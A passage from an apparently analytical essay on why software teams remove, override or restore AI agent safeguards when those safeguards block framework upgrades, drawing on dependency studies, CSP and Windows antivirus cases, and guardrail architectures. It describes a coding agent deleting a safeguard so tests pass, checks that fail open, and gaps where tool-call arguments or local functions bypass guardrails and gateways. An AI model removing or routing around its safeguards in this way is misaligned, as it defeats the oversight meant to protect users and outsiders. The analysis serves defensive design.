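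Overriding the constraint takes about as little work as removing the safeguard, though, and may keep all the protection. Most of the upgrades that Lei and colleagues tested still ran despite violating a constraint. If the same holds for safeguards, removal is clearly less work than an override only when the cap reflects a real incompatibility, as it did at NeMo Guardrails. But a team that overrides a cap without testing the result may end up with no more protection than if it had removed the safeguard, while believing it is still protected.

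### A model of the choice

Suppose a team reviews its safeguard every month. It gains by keeping the safeguard as long as

*b* + *p* > *m* + *c(t)*

- *b* is the loss that the safeguard prevents and that the team itself would bear, such as the cost of restoring a database the agent deleted.
- *p* is the expected penalty for removal, such as a fine or a lost contract, multiplied by its probability.
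- *m* is the cost of running the safeguard, including computing, delays and time spent on false alarms.
- *c(t)* is the cost of the blocked upgrade in month *t*.

All the figures that follow are illustrative, not estimates. Let *b* be $3,000 a month, *p* $1,000, *m* $1,500 and *c(t)* $500 × *t*. The two sides are equal when

3,000 + 1,000 = 1,500 + 500*t*

which gives *t* = 5. Before month five the team does better to keep the safeguard, and after month five it does better to remove it.

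*How Quickly Do Development Teams Update Their Vulnerable Dependencies?* (2024) argues that updating gets harder the longer a dependency stays outdated, so the burden of blocked upgrades grows over time. Showing that growth as a straight line is a simplification, because the burden might stay near zero for a year and then jump on the day someone reports a security hole.

With these figures, the team would wait out a 40-day block like the one at NeMo Guardrails, but not a permanent one like LLM Guard's. The result is sensitive to *b*, which is hard to estimate because it depends on incidents that didn't happen. Each $500 taken off *b* brings the break-even point forward by a month. A team that has never had an incident might put *b* at only $500, which would leave it no financial reason to keep the safeguard even if no upgrades were blocked.

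Some of the harm from an agent falls on outsiders, such as customers whose data it leaks. Suppose the safeguard also prevents $4,000 a month of this harm. To find what is best for everyone together, we add that amount and leave out the penalty, since a fine or a lost contract mostly moves money from the team to somebody else. The safeguard is then worth keeping while

3,000 + 4,000 > 1,500 + 500*t*

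or until month eleven. Between months five and eleven, the team saves money by removing a safeguard that is worth more than it costs. A penalty of $4,000 a month, equal to the harm to outsiders, would move the team's own break-even point to month eleven as well.

The monthly comparison leaves out repair. A team can pay once to make the safeguard compatible, after which *c(t)* falls to zero. If the repair costs $6,000, the totals over twelve months are:

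| Course | Cost to the team | Cost to the team and outsiders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the blocked safeguard all year | $57,000 | $57,000 |
| Remove it at once | $48,000 | $84,000 |
| Keep it for five months, then remove it | $43,000 | $64,000 |
| Repair it at once and keep it | $24,000 | $24,000 |

(While the safeguard is in place, the totals include its running cost and the cost of the blocked upgrade. After removal, they include the losses it would have prevented and, for the team, the penalty.)

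Repair is the team's cheapest option if it costs less than $25,000. But a repair may last only until the framework's next breaking release. With four such releases a year, the team would spend $24,000 on repairs and $18,000 on running costs, or $42,000 in total. That is only slightly less than the cost of keeping the safeguard for five months and then removing it.

So premise 4 depends heavily on how much work a repair takes, which varies a lot. Some blocks need only a new version cap, and others need a migration like the one at NeMo Guardrails. One team's patch can serve every other user of the safeguard, which also gives each team a reason to wait for somebody else to write it. Maintainers do accept outside help; when Venturini and colleagues submitted pull requests for unresolved npm breaks, maintainers merged half of them.

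Language models are also making repairs easier. *DepRepair* (2026) describes a system that turns evidence about a breaking update into migration rules and uses them to write a patch for the affected project. The team would still have to check that a repaired safeguard blocks what it should.

### What developers do with troublesome dependencies

When an ordinary package causes trouble, developers often go back to an older version. Cogo, Oliva and Hassan (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Dependency Downgrades in the npm Ecosystem*, found 19,651 downgrades in the histories of 461,548 npm packages. They read the commit messages, issues and release notes for a sample of 371 releases that contained a downgrade. Some developers had downgraded because of a defect, an unwelcome change or an incompatibility, and others to avoid future surprises.

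One project downgraded the web library jQuery to version 2 so that it would work with jQuery UI, an add-on. A team makes the same choice when it keeps an old agent framework so that its safeguard will still work.

In 49 per cent of the downgrades, developers replaced a range of versions with one specific version. That stops the immediate problem but also blocks later fixes until someone edits the constraint. The median downgrade came 34.8 days after the update, and only 5.6 per cent came within a day.

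These data can't show how often developers choose a downgrade over removal. Cogo and colleagues detected downgrades by comparing a dependency's version in two successive releases of a project, so they wouldn't have counted projects that dropped the dependency.

Venturini and colleagues' study of npm breaks includes removals. In 32 of the 64 cases, the package that caused the break fixed it, in a median of seven days. The affected package solved the problem itself in 13 cases, in a median of 134 days. A package between the two solved it in another 12, in a median of four days. Seven cases remained unresolved.

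A safeguard is often in that position, between a library that changed and the agent that stopped working. The four-day median is encouraging, but most of these breaks came from minor and patch releases, and a redesign like LangChain 1.0 takes longer to deal with.

Venturini and colleagues also recorded 48 changes that developers made to a dependency after a break:

| Change | Affected package | Package in between | Total |
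| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Upgrade | 20 | 9 | 29 |
| Downgrade | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Replacement | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Removal | 1 | 0 | 1 |

One removal in 48 seems to count against premise 4. In the npm security fixes described earlier, by contrast, more than half of the direct dependents that responded to a major-release fix removed the package. Keeping the package took only a small version change after most of Venturini's breaks, whereas a major release may require developers to rewrite code. Premise 4 therefore seems more plausible for a safeguard that needs a large migration than for one with a slightly outdated cap.

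Venturini and colleagues suggest that a package can be hard to remove when a project uses several of its features. Many safeguards are easier to remove because the agent calls them in only one or two places.

Abandoned packages are the closest parallel to a safeguard like LLM Guard. In *Understanding the Response to Open-Source Dependency Abandonment in the npm Ecosystem*, Miller, Jahanshahi and colleagues identified 4,108 widely used packages whose maintainers had stopped work between 2015 and 2020. They followed 2,288 active GitHub projects that depended directly on one of these packages. By September 2023, 419 of the projects (18 per cent) had removed the abandoned package, after an average of 13.5 months.

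The 18 per cent of projects that removed the package include some that switched to an alternative or a fork, or copied the code, so the share that went without its functions must be lower. Most projects kept the abandoned package, which fits LLM Guard's high download figures a year after its last release.

Two other results from the study suggest that safeguards might fare worse. Projects were 1.58 times as likely to remove a package at any given time if its maintainers had announced the end of maintenance, for example by archiving the repository, as Protect AI did with LLM Guard. Removal was also more common among projects with good development practices, such as regular dependency updates. If careful teams are more likely to install safeguards, they may also be quicker to drop an abandoned one, though perhaps for a maintained replacement.

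Removal seems more common when counted by developer instead of by project. *Understanding npm Developers' Practices, Challenges, and Recommendations for Secure Package Development* (2026) found that 51 of 75 respondents had at some point stopped using a dependency because of security concerns. Of these, 41 gave abandonment or deprecation as a reason. A developer may work with hundreds of packages over a career, so the removal rate for any one package could still be low.

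Interviews give some idea of how developers decide. Miller, He and colleagues, in *Designing Abandabot*, asked 22 open-source maintainers which of their dependencies would matter to them if abandoned. Their answers came down to four factors:

- how deeply the project's code relies on the package
- whether good alternatives exist
- how important the package's function is
- how strongly changes in surrounding software will force the project to act

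A safeguard on a fast-moving framework scores high on the last factor and often low on the first. Teams probably disagree about how important a safeguard is, much as maintainers disagreed about other packages. One maintainer didn't care whether a certain package was abandoned, because it had no effect on what the app did. Some took the same view of testing packages, which don't directly affect the finished product, while others considered them essential because of the guarantees they gave their users.

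Reluctance to do migration work can keep a safeguard in place or lead a team to remove it. Kula and colleagues suggest that developers update a library when they know of the opportunity, have the time and responsibility, and think the update serves the project's goals. *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (2022) summarises interviews in which developers described weighing vulnerabilities, breaking changes and policies against one another. A team that is reluctant to upgrade its framework has no need to remove a safeguard that blocks the upgrade. Once the team wants the upgrade, the same reluctance makes it less likely to spend a week repairing the safeguard.

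None of these studies reports protective software separately. They support the claim that large migrations lead some projects to drop packages, but they provide little evidence of how often a team goes without protection.

### Rules against removal, and other reasons for it

A team isn't always free to remove a safeguard. A customer's contract may require one, an auditor may ask for its records, or the law may require them. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, for example, requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically and the organisations using them to keep the logs for at least six months. In the model, such rules raise *p*. If *p* is $10,000 a month instead of $1,000, the break-even point moves from month five to month 23, which is longer than all but the worst blocks last.

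This is a good objection to premise 4 where the rules apply and somebody enforces them, but even enforced rules don't guarantee that the team keeps a working safeguard. A team can follow a rule that requires logs and still remove a filter, and an auditor who checks only a list of installed packages can't tell whether the agent still calls them.

Rules can also force a team to remove a safeguard. Miller and colleagues note in their study of abandoned packages that some organisations have explicit policies restricting end-of-life software. Under such a policy, a team might have to drop LLM Guard because its maintainers archived it, even if it still worked. A policy against known vulnerabilities could put similar pressure on a team whose safeguard blocks a security fix. We don't know whether rules have prevented more removals than they have caused.

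Another objection is that compatibility may be a minor cause of removals. False alarms, delays and running costs affect a team every month, while a block affects only teams that want an excluded version. Research reviewed in the Abandabot study gives this some support by analogy, since developers who receive too many irrelevant notifications from automated tools, including security alerts, often ignore the tools or stop using them. Mens and Decan also cite a study of 93,196 issues opened by Greenkeeper, a dependency-update bot for npm, which found many false alarms and a lot of extra work.

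A guardrail that wrongly refuses a request is harder to ignore than an unwanted notification, because it stops the agent from finishing its task. The pressure to switch it off should therefore be stronger, though how much stronger is unclear.

In the model, false alarms raise *m*. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 legitimate requests a month, and each one that the guardrail wrongly refuses costs the team $5. If these refusals aren't already included in the original $1,500, the results are:

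| Requests wrongly refused | Added monthly cost | Break-even point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $0 | Month 5 |
| 2% | $1,000 | Month 3 |
| 5% | $2,500 | Immediately |

At 5 per cent, the team has nothing to gain from the safeguard even before a block begins. At 2 per cent, the team removes the safeguard after three months of a block. It would probably blame the version conflict, but it would have waited two months longer if the safeguard had been more accurate.

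Everyday drawbacks probably cause more removals than version conflicts do, because they affect more teams more of the time. But compatibility still matters, since a team that has put up with a mediocre guardrail for a year may remove it only when an upgrade gives the team a reason to look at the code again.

### When a coding agent makes the change

AI agents increasingly edit dependency lists. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, examined 117,062 dependency changes in pull requests to 2,807 popular GitHub repositories. Coding agents made 53,277 of these changes, of which 45 per cent added a dependency, 29.5 per cent removed one and 25.5 per cent changed a version.

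That is about 15,700 removals, but the study doesn't report what the removed packages did, so it doesn't show how many were safeguards. Many may have been unused packages, or old ones that the agent was replacing. Agents also don't seem to remove packages unusually often, since subtracting the additions and updates from the human total leaves about 37 per cent of human changes as removals. This comparison is loose, because the agents and the humans may have been working on different kinds of tasks.

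The counts need some caution. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) used the same collection of pull requests but found only 2,128 new dependencies, in 1.3 per cent of the 26,760 agent pull requests it examined, while Singla and colleagues' percentages imply about 24,000. Twist and Zhang covered fewer programming languages but included about four-fifths of the agents' pull requests, so most of the gap probably comes from how each team identified a new dependency. The number of removals may be just as sensitive to the method.

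The stronger reason for concern is how people judge an agent's work. Singla and colleagues point out that most benchmarks for coding agents check whether the code runs and passes its tests, and that a bad dependency choice can pass those tests. If a developer asks an agent to upgrade a framework and get the tests passing, and a safeguard blocks the upgrade, deleting the safeguard may be the quickest way to finish. The tests will still pass unless one of them sends a forbidden request. Twist and Zhang cite evidence that agents often struggle to install packages and resolve conflicts, which would make them more likely to delete the safeguard.

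Agents may also choose dependencies that lead to more blocked upgrades later. They chose versions with known vulnerabilities in 2.46 per cent of their additions and updates, compared with 1.64 per cent for humans. Of the vulnerable versions agents chose, 36.8 per cent needed a major upgrade to reach a fixed release, compared with 12.9 per cent for humans. A safeguard that caps a dependency below its next major version would block the fixes that need a major upgrade.

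On the other hand, an agent that can write a compatibility patch makes repair less work, and in the model teams repair a safeguard rather than remove it when repair takes little work. The outcome may depend on what the developer asks for. An instruction to "upgrade the framework" allows the agent to remove the safeguard, but adding "and keep the safeguard working" rules that out and gives the agent a requirement to test. Singla and colleagues propose a benchmark that would measure whether agents follow a written dependency policy. Its four kinds of task cover reusing packages, adding them and choosing safe versions, but none tests whether an agent leaves a protective package in place.

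## Uptake and retention of earlier protective tools

The argument's fifth premise concerns how many removed safeguards come back, and AI guardrail libraries are too new to show this. Longer records exist for bots that propose dependency updates, a setting that makes one of those bots wait, antivirus software on Windows, and a security policy that websites send to browsers. None of these tools supervises an AI agent, so the evidence is by analogy.

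### Dependency update bots

Greenkeeper, an early update bot for npm, opened a pull request for each new version of a project's dependencies, and developers could merge, close or ignore it. *Can Automated Pull Requests Encourage Software Developers to Upgrade Out-of-Date Dependencies?* (Mirhosseini and Parnin, 2017) compared 2,578 JavaScript projects that used Greenkeeper with 1,273 that used no such tool. The projects with the bot upgraded their dependencies 1.6 times as often, or 1.5 times as often excluding upgrades that developers later reversed.

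Developers merged only 32 per cent of the bot's pull requests. They had some reason for caution, since about a quarter of the automated builds failed after a version change. Another 3,619 projects only displayed a badge that turned red when their dependencies became outdated, and they upgraded 1.4 times as often as projects with no tool. A simple reminder may therefore achieve much of what a bot does. But the projects chose their own tools, and those that chose a bot or a badge may already have been more diligent.

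Greenkeeper shut down in June 2020, so no project still uses it. Its users could move to other bots, such as GitHub's Dependabot. *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* covers 1,823 active projects, each of which had merged at least ten of Dependabot's pull requests. Of these, 206 (11.3 per cent) had dropped the bot's version updates within about two years of its launch. But 141 of the 206 had switched to other automation, in most cases a rival bot called Renovate. That leaves 65 projects with no known replacement:

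*retention of Dependabot* = 1 − 206/1,823 = 88.7%

*retention of automatic updates* = 1 − 65/1,823 = 96.4%

The same distinction applies to AI safeguards. A team that replaces LLM Guard with NeMo Guardrails counts as a lost user of LLM Guard, but its agent still has a filter.

Both percentages are probably too high for adopters in general, because the ten-merge threshold leaves out projects that gave up early. However, a project that stops the version updates can still get Dependabot's security alerts, which need no configuration file.

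The researchers found documented reasons for only 27 of the 206 departures, and some projects gave several. Nine projects complained of too many notifications, seven wanted to combine related updates, and seven used a package manager that Dependabot couldn't handle. Five of those last seven had trouble with version 2 of Yarn, an alternative to npm. Those five are the closest parallel to a blocking safeguard, because the teams wanted newer software and gave up the tool that didn't work with it.

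Dependabot has since gained the missing features. It can group updates, which GitHub's *Tame Dependabot* (2024) recommends, and GitHub (2025) announced support for newer versions of several package managers. Nobody seems to have counted how many projects returned to Dependabot, and those that were happy with Renovate had little reason to switch back.

### A setting that makes the bot wait

Dependabot's cooldown setting, which delays updates to new releases by a set number of days, has no code or dependencies of its own. A developer switches it on by adding two lines to a Dependabot configuration:

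```yaml
cooldown:
  default-days: 7
```

*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* tracked 1,462 popular repositories from the cooldown setting's launch in July 2025 to the end of April 2026, and found that 135 (9.2 per cent) adopted it. GitHub's *Dependabot supports configuration of a minimum package age* (2025) listed less noise as the first benefit, but of the 92 repositories with a known motive, 83 mentioned security and only six gave maintenance alone.

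In 43 cases the prompt was a warning from a linter, a program that checks files for likely mistakes. Many maintainers may not have considered a cooldown until a tool flagged that it was missing.

None of the 135 repositories had dropped the setting entirely by the end of the study. This is the strongest counterexample to the idea that teams tend to lose their protective tools. It also fits the argument's conclusion about coupling, since a setting with no code of its own can block very little.

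Even so, cooldown settings stopped Dependabot from running in some repositories, because it didn't yet support them for every type of package. Maintainers removed cooldowns from nine configurations, each covering one package type in one repository, while they dealt with faults like this. They later restored all of them except one in the Node.js repository.

That high rate of restoration counts against premise 5. But seven of the eight restorations were in repositories belonging to one organisation, Homebrew, which makes a package manager, so they may reflect the decisions of only a few people.

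The observation period was also short. Adoption rose fastest in March and April 2026, so many repositories had used the setting for only a few weeks when the study ended. Dependabot's own record suggests that this is too soon to expect many losses. More than 85 per cent of the projects that dropped the bot did so over 90 days after adopting it, which means that at most 1.7 per cent of all the projects dropped it sooner. If 135 repositories abandoned cooldowns at that rate, the chance of seeing no losses in the first 90 days would be about

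(1 − 0.017)^135 ≈ 0.10

So the absence of losses is only weak evidence that cooldowns last longer than Dependabot itself did. The count also leaves out repositories whose maintainers deleted the whole Dependabot configuration, and some of those maintainers may have been unhappy with the cooldown.

In July 2026 GitHub made a three-day wait the default for Dependabot version updates (GitHub, *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026). Security updates are exempt. Uptake among Dependabot users should now be far above 9 per cent, because projects get the wait unless they opt out.

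### When antivirus software held back Windows updates

In January 2018 Microsoft released Windows updates that included protection against Meltdown and Spectre, two families of processor flaws that could let a program read data it shouldn't see. Some antivirus products were incompatible with the updates. These products made unsupported calls into the memory of the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the calls could crash a computer and leave it unable to start (Microsoft, 2018).

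Microsoft therefore withheld the updates from computers whose antivirus software had not signaled that it was compatible. The software signaled this by writing a particular key to the registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings. Computers without the key did not receive the January security fixes or the ones that followed.

Microsoft's check prevented crashes by not offering some computers an update, a failure that was easier for their owners to miss than a crash.

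Antivirus vendors responded quickly. Microsoft didn't publish a list of incompatible products, but Computerworld reported that security researcher Kevin Beaumont was tracking more than 40 products in a public spreadsheet. By 11 January nearly all the well-known products were compatible, though about a dozen didn't yet set the key automatically. Microsoft provided no tool for adding the key, so Trend Micro offered its customers several ways to get it.

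Microsoft lifted the check for Windows 10 on 13 March and for Windows 7 and 8.1 on 10 April. The block had lasted about ten weeks on Windows 10 and fourteen on the older versions. Microsoft said it would still hold back updates from computers with antivirus drivers it knew to be incompatible.

Uninstalling the antivirus software didn't help on Windows 7, because a computer without any had nothing to write the key and still didn't get the updates (gHacks, *Windows 7 PCs without antivirus solution can't receive new updates*, 2018). Microsoft advised owners to install a compatible product, such as its free Security Essentials. Owners could set the key by hand if they couldn't run any antivirus software.

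Setting the key by hand was much like overriding a version constraint. It took a few minutes, but if the computer still had an incompatible product, it could let through an update that caused a crash.

Windows 10 owners had an easier option because Microsoft's built-in Defender set the key. They could replace an incompatible product with Defender and have both protection and updates. In the removal model described earlier, a team removes a safeguard to unblock an upgrade. Microsoft's rule took away much of the benefit of removal, since most people needed a compatible antivirus program to get the updates without editing the registry.

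Microsoft's account doesn't include how many people removed their antivirus software or later reinstalled it, so this episode can't be used to test premise 5. It does show that an industry-wide block can end within months when the platform owner sets a clear condition and vendors stand to lose customers by not meeting it.

### Content Security Policy

A Content Security Policy (CSP) is a set of rules that a website sends along with its pages and the visitor's browser enforces. For example, this rule allows scripts only from the site itself and one other server:

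`script-src 'self' https://cdn.example.com`

If an attacker inserts a script from somewhere else into the page, the browser won't run it. Other rules make the browser use encrypted connections, or control which sites can display the page inside a frame. Attackers use frames to trick people into clicking something they can't see.

In *Complex Security Policy?*, Roth, Barron and colleagues used Internet Archive copies to follow 10,000 popular sites from 2012 to 2018. Of the 1,233 sites that had enforced a Content Security Policy (CSP) for at least one day, 1,032 were enforcing one in December 2018, so about 16 per cent had stopped. Including sites that had only tested a policy, 294 had given up on CSP, 79 of them after using it for at least a year. The study on cooldowns was too short to show whether users drop a tool after a year or more.

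Script rules are tightly coupled to the rest of a site. If an advertising company starts loading its code from a new server, the browser blocks that code until the site's operators add the server to their list. A rule that upgrades connections to encrypted ones needs much less upkeep. One would therefore expect sites to abandon script rules more often than the others:

| What the rules control | Sites using them in December 2018 | Sites that had given them up | Share that gave up |
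| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scripts | 421 | 63 | 13% |
| Encrypted connections | 450 | 46 | 9% |
| Framing | 409 | 69 | 14% |

(The share is the number that gave up divided by the sum of the two counts. A site can appear in more than one row, and the sites that gave up had tried CSP for at least a month.)

Sites dropped script rules somewhat more often than encryption rules, but no more often than framing rules. Timing may explain part of the difference between script and encryption rules, since most encryption rules dated from 2017 or 2018 and sites had had less time to drop them. These figures give little support to the idea that tighter coupling leads to more removals.

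The effects of coupling are much clearer before a site enforces its rules. In CSP's report-only mode, the browser records what a policy would have blocked but doesn't block it. Roth and colleagues found 449 sites that had tested content restrictions this way, and only 130 of them (29 per cent) went on to enforce such restrictions. Most of the others never enforced a policy of any kind.

Sites that did enforce script rules usually weakened them. Almost 90 per cent of the script policies in December 2018 included `unsafe-inline`, which permits scripts written directly into the page. Those are among the scripts an attacker is most likely to inject, so a policy with this exception gives little protection against them.

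Airbnb took more than three years to get a strict policy working. The company began testing in November 2014, enforced a policy on 1 May 2015 and switched it off eight days later. It switched the policy back on after another 13 days, but for more than two and a half years the policy let any encrypted site supply scripts. Airbnb first enforced a limited list of sites in January 2018, dropped it within three days and enforced one again in March.

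To find out why 63 sites had dropped their script rules, the researchers opened archived copies of the sites' pages. On 15 of the sites, they found content that broke the site's last policy, and on nine of those, some of the content came from third parties. There were probably more cases, because archived pages don't always load properly. Another 25 sites had policies with growing lists of third parties, which suggests that the operators got tired of maintaining them.

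GitHub made its CSP easier to maintain by dropping Google Analytics and moving its scripts to its own servers, and eventually needed only one permitted source. Dropbox described its policy in 2015 and also still uses one, according to Report URI's *Dropbox wrote down how they deployed CSP*. Both companies can spare far more engineers for this work than most website owners can.

*Security*, a chapter of HTTP Archive's 2025 report on the state of the web, found CSP on 21.9 per cent of sites, up from 18.5 per cent a year earlier. `unsafe-inline` appeared in 92 per cent of script rules, though browsers ignore it in some policies that use newer features. Report URI (2026), a company that sells CSP monitoring, found `unsafe-inline` in 46.8 per cent of 170,057 policies. That figure is probably lower because it includes policies that don't restrict scripts.

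These totals can't show how many sites abandoned their policies, since new adopters may outnumber them. They also count a weak policy the same as a strict one. A survey of AI safeguards would have the same problem if it counted a guardrail as retained after the team had switched off most of its checks.

### Coupling, visible failures and restoration

| Tool | What it is coupled to | How people notice a fault | What restoring it takes |
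| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Update bot | Package managers and their files | Missing or faulty pull requests | A configuration file, or another bot |
| Cooldown setting | Dependabot's support for each package type | Dependabot stops opening pull requests | Two lines of configuration |
| Antivirus software | The Windows kernel | A crash, or updates that don't arrive | Installing a compatible version |
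| CSP script rules | Every source of scripts on the site | Parts of a page stop working | Switching the policy on, and updating its list of sources |

Coupling alone doesn't predict which tools people drop. Dependabot works outside the application it updates, yet 11 per cent of projects dropped it in less than two years. Only 13 per cent of sites dropped CSP script rules, and some had several years to do so. Projects seem to have dropped Dependabot because of its notifications at least as often as because of its incompatibilities.

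The more tightly coupled tools were harder to run at full strength. Sites that kept their script rules nearly always weakened them, while repositories with a cooldown raised the general delay on six occasions, from three or four days to seven, and never lowered it. The comparison is loose because the cooldown study was short and covered popular repositories whose maintainers were unusually interested in security.

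Premise 5 remains largely untested. The cooldown setting is the only one of these tools for which restorations were counted, and the count covers only three organisations, two of which restored it. Airbnb also restored its policy. In each of these cases the maintainers still wanted the protection and had removed it because of a specific fault. A team that removes a guardrail because nobody thinks it is worth the trouble is much less likely to restore it, even if doing so takes only two lines.

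Maintainers may also need a reminder. Homebrew's maintainers had a reason to return to Dependabot's configuration because they were already investigating why it had stopped opening pull requests. Website operators get no such reminder when a site loses its CSP, because it looks the same to visitors. The linters that prompted 43 repositories to adopt a cooldown could help, because they would presumably show the same warning again if maintainers deleted the setting.

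## How attachment to other software affects a safeguard's compatibility

Maintainers can make a safeguard less likely to block upgrades by changing how it connects to the agent. A library runs inside the agent's process, and the agent's code calls it directly. A plug-in attaches to an agent framework, which calls it at fixed points called hooks. A separate service runs as its own program and receives messages over a network. It is called a gateway if the agent's traffic has to pass through it. The operating system can also limit what the agent's process may do, usually through a sandbox.

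| Attachment | What it relies on | How often that changes | Typical sign of a mismatch | What the agent then does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Library | Language runtime, shared packages, format of model responses | Python yearly, some packages every few weeks | Version conflict or import error | Usually stops, but continues unprotected if the data has moved |
| Plug-in | The framework's hooks and message types | With framework releases, sometimes several a week | Version conflict, startup error, or a hook that never runs | Stops on an error, continues unprotected if the hook never runs |
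| Service or gateway | Network interfaces of the service and the model provider | Irregularly | Rejected request or unreadable reply | Depends on the settings for failed checks |
| Operating-system limit | Kernel features and security settings | About twice a year for Landlock, a Linux sandboxing feature | Permission error or startup warning | Stops, or continues with partial or no protection |

One product can come in several forms. NeMo Guardrails is a Python library, but NVIDIA also provides a server and a LangChain plug-in for it.

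### Libraries and plug-ins

A library shares the agent's Python environment, so it can cause all the version conflicts described earlier. It can also break when no versions conflict. In version 0.18, NeMo Guardrails moved the model's reasoning from the start of its message to a separate field, and NVIDIA asked users to update any code that parsed the old format. A team's own filter that searched the message for reasoning would have found nothing and raised no error.

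NVIDIA's plug-in depends on several details of how LangChain works. According to NVIDIA's *Agent Middleware*, LangChain calls the plug-in's hooks before and after every model call. If the plug-in rejects the input, it makes LangChain jump to the end of the agent's loop of model and tool calls. If it rejects the output, it replaces the model's response with a refusal that contains no tool calls, and the loop ends because there is nothing left to run. A LangChain release that renamed the hooks could disable the plug-in, and one that let agents continue after a response without tool calls would weaken it.

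Although the plug-in runs inside the loop, it checks only the text of each message. A tool call's arguments are in a different field, so an agent could email somebody's social security number without triggering a check. Tool results also skip the input checks.

Some output checks wrongly flag the empty text that often accompanies a tool call. NVIDIA suggests disabling output checks as a workaround, but warns that this removes protection against harmful tool results. A small mismatch between the checks and LangChain's message format can therefore lead a team to switch off part of a safeguard, even when no upgrade is involved.

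### What a separate service costs

A safeguard that runs as a separate service has its own Python environment, so its packages can't conflict with the agent's. A team could run a safeguard that needs LangChain 0.3 beside an agent that uses LangChain 1.1.

The main drawback of a gateway is that it can inspect only the traffic that passes through it. It can check the tool calls a model requests, because the model's reply contains them, but not what the agent's code does with them. If an agent calls a model through a gateway and then deletes a file with a local function, the deletion never reaches the gateway. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, overstates this limit in the documentation for its LangChain plug-in, where it says a gateway covers every client at once but cannot see individual tool calls.

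A gateway can also sit between the agent and its tools. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes checking tool calls at a gateway for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools. Calls to tools that run as local functions would bypass the gateway.

Many rules can be enforced without access to the agent's internal steps. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) examined the safety and security requirements in three benchmarks for specialised agents, such as an airline's customer-service agent. Fixed rules could enforce 74 per cent of the requirements. Of those, 95 per cent, or about 70 per cent of all the requirements, needed only simple checks, mostly on the inputs to a tool. One rule forbids the agent to cancel a trip if the customer has already flown part of it. An airline could put that check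 in its booking system, where it would work with any agent framework. These agents had a fixed set of tools, though, and a coding agent that can run any command would be harder to cover this way.

The network probably adds little delay. Suppose an agent makes ten model calls, with a check before and after each. If each trip to the service takes 5 milliseconds, the 20 trips add a tenth of a second. If each check also calls a language model and takes half a second, the checks add ten seconds, but a library running the same checks would add that too. NeMo Guardrails can hide some of this delay by running the input check while the main model generates its response.

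The service is also one more thing that can fail. Suppose the model provider and the gateway each work 99.9 per cent of the time, and their failures are independent. The agent needs both, so its availability is

0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 99.8%

and its downtime in a 30-day month doubles from 43 minutes to 86. This assumes that the gateway fails closed, meaning that nothing gets through when a check can't run. If the team sets the checks to fail open and traffic can bypass the gateway, the agent keeps working through those extra 43 minutes without the safeguard.

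Checks can fail open by accident too. Before version 0.24, NeMo Guardrails could count an unreadable reply from its content-safety model as a successful check. Its server could also return a passing result when the requested checks couldn't run on the messages it received. NVIDIA changed both cases to produce errors.

A service also has to keep up with model providers. The changelog for version 0.22 includes fixes for OpenAI's reasoning models, which required dropping two settings and renaming a third. Version 0.24.1 added a fix for reading replies from NVIDIA's own Nemotron 3.5.

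### Limits set by the operating system

Operating-system limits are the safeguards least affected by changes to an agent framework, because they depend on the machine. Upgrading the framework doesn't change which files the kernel lets a process open.

*Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) describes ten versions of the interface Linux programs use to restrict their own access. Version 4 added limits on TCP connections, and version 10 added limits on UDP, another network protocol. The kernel enforces only the kinds of restriction that a program names, so a system update doesn't break the program by making its existing sandbox stricter.

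Problems arise when the kernel is older than the one the program was written for. Salaün recommends a best-effort approach, in which the program checks the interface version and drops any restrictions the kernel doesn't support. On a kernel with interface version 3, an agent with file and network rules would get only the file rules. If Landlock is missing, Salaün's sample code prints a message and continues. OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for coding agents (2026), lets the team choose between best effort and a strict mode that fails if the kernel doesn't support the required version.

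Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, builds its Linux sandbox with a program called bubblewrap. In version 0.115.0, OpenAI's developers switched to a bundled copy, and the sandbox started failing on some Ubuntu machines. Ubuntu's security settings allowed the system's own copy to work but not the bundled one, according to viyatb-oai in *fix(linux-sandbox): prefer system /usr/bin/bwrap when available*. The developers fixed the mismatch, which their own change had caused, by using the system's copy where there is one.

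Agents respond differently when a sandbox can't start:

- On WSL1, an old way of running Linux programs on Windows, Codex refuses to run commands that need the sandbox, according to OpenAI.
- In an earlier version of Codex, viyatb-oai added a fallback to Landlock alone for machines that didn't allow the full sandbox.
- Bike4Mind's *Sandbox Troubleshooting* says its command-line agent shows a warning and runs commands with no sandbox.

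Some Linux distributions have a restriction that blocks the sandbox, and OpenAI's *Sandbox* gives a command to turn that restriction off. The command turns it off for every program on the machine, so the owner weakens one safeguard to run another.

Developers can also mistake the effects of a working sandbox for a fault. Apache Magpie's *Sandbox troubleshooting* lists failures that look like unrelated bugs, such as an agent that can't connect to Docker. A developer who doesn't recognise the cause may grant the agent full access to get the task done.

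The kernel also can't distinguish an acceptable refund from an excessive one. A team that needs rules that make such distinctions has to combine the sandbox with checks closer to the agent or its tools.

### How NeMo Guardrails loosened its tie to LangChain

After the conflict over LangChain 1.x, NVIDIA made LangChain optional in NeMo Guardrails 0.22, released on 22 May. NVIDIA (2026) said that many customers had asked for less dependence on LangChain. The announcement doesn't mention version conflicts, though they may have prompted some of the requests.

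The toolkit used to connect to language models through LangChain. It now has its own client, which sends requests directly to any provider that accepts OpenAI's format. In *feat(llm): add LangChain adapter and framework registry*, Pouyanpi (2026) divided the work into eight stages. The developers defined their own types for messages and responses, wrapped LangChain in an adapter that used those types, and rewrote the rest of the code to match. They could then move the LangChain code into a separate folder.

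Models from OpenAI, Azure and NVIDIA, and local models run with Ollama, work without LangChain. NVIDIA's *Supported LLMs* still lists LangChain as a requirement for connecting to Anthropic, Cohere and Google models, and for Hugging Face models that run inside the same process. Users of these models must install LangChain themselves and set an environment variable, or find an endpoint that accepts OpenAI's format.

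Most existing configurations needed no changes, according to NVIDIA's *Migrating to 0.22*. Others needed a short rewrite. For a model on a team's own server, run with the software vLLM, the main changes were:

```yaml
# 0.21
engine: vllm_openai
parameters:
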